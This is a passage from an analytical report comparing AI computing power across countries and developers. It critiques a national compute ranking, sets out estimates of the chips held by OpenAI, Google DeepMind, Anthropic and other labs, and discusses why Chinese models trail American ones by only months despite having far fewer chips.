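The figures for France and China are at least physically possible, or nearly so, but those for the Gulf states and South Korea are not, because each chip would have to do the work of more than a hundred H100s.

TRG Datacenters ranked countries by their total computing power, using data on 746 clusters from an Epoch AI dataset. The totals almost certainly include planned sites. The ranking gives the Emirates 6.4 gigawatts, most of which can only be the country's planned 5-gigawatt campus. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reported that construction had begun on only the first gigawatt. In October, S&P Global (2025) still described OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abu Dhabi as a plan. South Korea's 3.0 gigawatts also equals the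 size of a project that developers had only announced.

Including planned sites would also explain the strange chip counts. A developer may announce a campus's power or computing capacity years before choosing its chips, so the project adds to a country's H100e but not to its chip total.

But planned sites don't explain the whole 23.1 million. At the efficiency of OpenAI's site in Abilene, 6.4 gigawatts would run about 8 million H100e. The remaining factor of three may come from an assumption about more efficient future chips or from a mix of number formats.

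The ranking understated China's computing power. It listed 230 Chinese clusters, more than for any other country, but gave them a total of only 400,000 H100e. The official Chinese figure for June 2025 converts to twice as much. Voronoi attributed China's low score to older processors, but missing sites are at least as likely a cause. The ranking gave the Emirates 58 times as much computing power as China because it counted unbuilt data centers in the Emirates and left out working ones in China.

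Voronoi's commentary added mistakes. It described the top ten countries' combined 79 million H100e as about 79 exaflops, but that many H100s would provide about 78,000 exaflops at 16-bit precision. In 2026 Voronoi published the 79 million total again and credited it to Epoch AI's dataset. By then, Epoch AI's own count of chip sales gave a world total of about 20 million H100e.

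## Compare what the leading developers can use

At the end of 2026, the five largest American AI developers will have, on average, about ten times as much computing power as the five largest Chinese ones, according to Pilz and Khan's December study. National totals can't show this gap because most chips in both countries are used for something other than developing leading models. Without ByteDance, which rents many of its chips abroad, the ratio would be about 18 to 1. Analysts disagree about how much the gap matters, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones.

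### What the other chips do

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably uses less than half of what Google has running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that about half of Google's capacity served its cloud business in 2025. Some of that capacity ran DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, but much of it went to outside companies such as Anthropic. Google also needs chips for search, translation, maps and advertising. Meta seems to use about half of its chips for its laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and about half to recommend posts and advertisements.

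| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | — | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | — | 0.6–0.7 million | — |

The five developers' totals add up to about 6.2 million H100e, or 31 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. It is fairer to compare them with the chips that were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates these at about 16 million H100e if installation takes three months, which puts the five developers' share just under 40 percent. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share rises to about half, though a longer delay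 would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. The five therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Smaller language-model developers, companies running open models, and work on video, biology and robotics probably account for much of the rest.

### How good the estimates are

OpenAI's figure has the best support, because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, which implies about 1,100 watts per H100e. A separate calculation, dividing OpenAI's 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices, gives 1.64 million H100e, within 6 percent of the main estimate.

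The evidence on Anthropic's computing power conflicts. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That is 74 percent of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing. If computing power had been proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, which is below Epoch AI's range. Anthropic may have spent less relative to its capacity because it added most of that capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. One campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, and the company rents a good deal of capacity elsewhere, so a total of over a million is plausible.

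For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 3.42 million H100e that Google had running and estimates DeepMind's share of each half:

3.42 million × (50% cloud × 35% + 50% internal × 57%) = about 1.6 million H100e

Google disclosed the 50–50 split, but the 35 and 57 percent figures are mostly guesswork, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The Meta estimate has the same weakness because it depends on a rough 52 percent share for the laboratory.

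xAI's total has since become harder to interpret. In 2026 the company agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. A count by developer should move those chips to Anthropic, even though SpaceX, xAI's parent company, still owns them.

Cloud providers also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes the chips used for this in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them, and they make up roughly 10 percent of it. OpenAI's total leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Including them could raise that total by as much as a quarter.

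### The largest developers in each country

Epoch AI has so far published estimates only for American developers, so the comparison with China comes from Pilz and Khan. They project that at the end of 2026 the top five American developers will have an average of 1.37 million B300e each, and the top five Chinese developers 130,000. Their 80 percent interval for the ratio is between 6 to 1 and 18 to 1.

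The American average may turn out higher than 3.1 million H100e, which is 2.5 times the average in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power during 2026. If they do, and the other three developers double theirs, the average will be about 1.6 million B300e and the ratio about 12 to 1.

The Chinese average depends heavily on Seed, ByteDance's AI research division. Pilz and Khan estimate that Seed has 350,000 B300e, more than half of the Chinese top five's combined 650,000.

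| Chinese developers | Average (B300e) | Lead of the average top American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 350,000 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Top five | 130,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Top five, if Seed lost 250,000 rented B300e | 80,000 | 17 to 1 |
| Top five without Seed | 75,000 | 18 to 1 |
| DeepSeek alone | 35,000 | 39 to 1 |

The largest developer raises the average much more in China than in the United States. Leaving out Seed cuts the Chinese average by 42 percent, while leaving out OpenAI would have cut the American average at the end of 2025 by 10 percent.

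The third row shows how much Seed's computing power could depend on rentals. If ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Malaysia reaches full size, Seed uses all of it, and the November rule then ends the contract, Seed would be left with 100,000 B300e, not far above the other large Chinese developers. This is an extreme case, because the cluster may still be below full size and some of its chips may serve TikTok.

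DeepSeek's 35,000 B300e equal about 79,000 H100e, roughly as much as Huawei's Horinger campus has. OpenAI already had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023.

The five American developers will use about 39 percent of the computing power in American use, and the five Chinese developers about 30 percent of the computing power in Chinese use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the amount of computing power in a single project matters most, and in its scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its computing power into one national effort. Two-thirds of what Chinese companies will use at the end of 2026 is about 1.4 million B300e, about as much as each of the five American developers will use on average. Pooling that much would require China to take chips away from shopping sites, video apps and most of its AI companies. China also couldn't easily combine the chips its companies rent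 abroad with those at home.

### Evidence that the gap holds China back

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers within days. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company said (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models.

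DeepSeek began restricting its website and app on November 15. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that users could no longer continue a long conversation after 72 hours of inactivity. With long files, the app read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens. In both cases, DeepSeek told users that the reason was insufficient computing power.

These statements are good evidence that demand exceeded capacity, but they don't measure the gap with the United States. American developers have also competed for scarce chips, and Epoch AI found that rental prices had risen about 30 percent by May 2026.

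A shortage of computing power should slow research less than it reduces service to users. A developer with a tenth of the chips can answer roughly a tenth as many questions with the same model. In research, it can drop its least promising experiments, and some steps have to wait for earlier results anyway. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one may do research only 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same rule held for larger gaps, a lead of 10 to 1 would make research about 3 times as fast, and a lead of 39 to 1, the gap DeepSeek faces, would make it about 6 times as fast. The rule is a rough guide at best, and applying it to a gap of 39 to 1 is speculative.

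The gap in computing power for research may also be smaller than the gap in total computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development and most of the rest to serve users. A Chinese developer with few customers could devote a larger share to research.

Computing power can also affect research by influencing where researchers work. Dan Wang argues in Freedom Frequency that researchers from China move to the United States partly because they can use far more chips there.

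### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Estimates of China's lag range from two months to a year. After Kimi K3 came out, Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the model-testing site Arena, thought that open models, especially Chinese ones, might be only two to three months behind, according to ifeng's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026). Earlier that week, an unnamed Anthropic executive quoted in the same article had put Anthropic's lead at 6 to 12 months. Mozilla estimated that China's open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In November, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months.

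The gap in computing power can also be expressed as time. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so:

lag in years = log(ratio) ÷ log(4)

A 10-to-1 ratio in computing power corresponds to a lag of about 20 months. Seed's lag is 12 months, and DeepSeek's is about 32. Chinese models are therefore closer to the frontier than their developers' chips alone would suggest, and each side of the dispute has an explanation for this.

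RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have much less effect on a single training run than on a country's whole AI industry. The size of past training runs supports this. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, when it owned hundreds of thousands. DeepSeek's estimated computing power in 2026 could support about five runs of that size at once. Leading models now need more, but a developer can still make one competitive model with a small fraction of a rival's chips. The developer will have less computing power left for failed attempts, smaller experiments and serving users.

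Others give more credit to efficient methods. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum, who says Chinese laboratories cut the complexity of "attention" calculations by a factor of about ten. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token, or piece of text, to the others. In the standard method, each token is compared with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons. If the model instead compared each token with only the 2,000 most relevant earlier ones, it would need about 200 million, plus the work of choosing them. The saving applies only to attention, and American laboratories can adopt methods that Chinese ones publish.

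Osmonbekov also cites Larridin, a company that tracks how businesses use AI. In its customers' engineering work, Chinese models handled about 75 percent of tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the American models' cost. That matters to a business choosing a model, but it doesn't mean the Chinese models needed only a fifth of the computing power, because American companies may have higher profit margins.

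Kimi K3, the model that did most to shrink estimates of China's lag, fits the efficiency argument poorly because Moonshot built it by scaling up. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) explains that Moonshot got close to the frontier by putting much more into the first stage of training. The company had previously relied more on reinforcement learning and on distillation, which means training on another model's answers.

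Distillation is another explanation. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it to extract capabilities worth billions from American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. If the accusation is correct, the Chinese models owe part of their quality to chips that are included in every count of American laboratories' computing power.

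The size of the lag also depends on the test. Osmonbekov cites a Stanford report that put Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead of DeepSeek's earlier in 2026. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and American study, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The low score doesn't prove that Moonshot lacked chips, because the company may have spent little effort on hacking skills. But a small gap on one general ranking is weak evidence that Chinese developers have caught up on the hardest tasks.

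Compute figures help in judging how many people each developer can serve and how many large projects it can run at once, and the American advantage in both is hard to dispute. They aren't enough to determine which country has the better model.

### Chinese models on American-owned chips

A Chinese developer can reach more users than its own chips could serve by releasing its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. At least 16 companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to Bresnick. American companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also run Chinese models on American-designed chips. They can do so without giving a Chinese company access to the chips, so the November rule on remote access does little to stop them.

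Moonshot's pause in July came before it had released K3's weights, which it planned to do by July 27. Until then, new customers depended on Moonshot's own capacity. After a release, an American cloud could serve customers Moonshot had turned away.

However, other companies' chips don't ease the shortage of computing power for research. Moonshot can't redirect an American provider's chips from serving customers to testing a new training method for a week. For a similar reason, Epoch AI hesitates to count the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models as OpenAI's own. A fair comparison should include outside providers for both countries' developers or for neither.

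Releasing the weights can also reduce a developer's revenue, because some customers will pay a cloud company instead. But Bresnick says Chinese developers earn money when others deploy their models, and Huxiu reports that they are trying custom licenses to collect more of that money.

### Chips or money

Chinese developers have less money as well as fewer chips. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that both American export controls and limited capital were holding back Chinese start-ups. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI buildout at 15 to 20 percent of American investment. The difference in revenue is greater. Huxiu puts the combined annual revenue of three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, at about $2 billion,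 compared with over $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic.

A shortage of either chips or money could produce a ratio of 10 to 1, but the remedies differ. Looser export controls would do little for a company that couldn't afford more chips. Moonshot seems to have been short of chips, because it turned away people who were ready to pay. DeepSeek's case is less clear because the service it limited was free, though some users responded that they would pay for a subscription.

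DeepSeek doesn't seem short of cash, though. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, would like to spend the money from its first outside funding round, about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), within half a year, according to notes from an investor meeting cited by Huxiu. DeepSeek and Zhipu are each building gigawatt-scale data centers. A one-gigawatt data center filled with Huawei's Ascend 950 chips would provide about 280,000 H100e, more than three times DeepSeek's estimated total for the end of 2026. It would take about 550,000 chips, over half of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.
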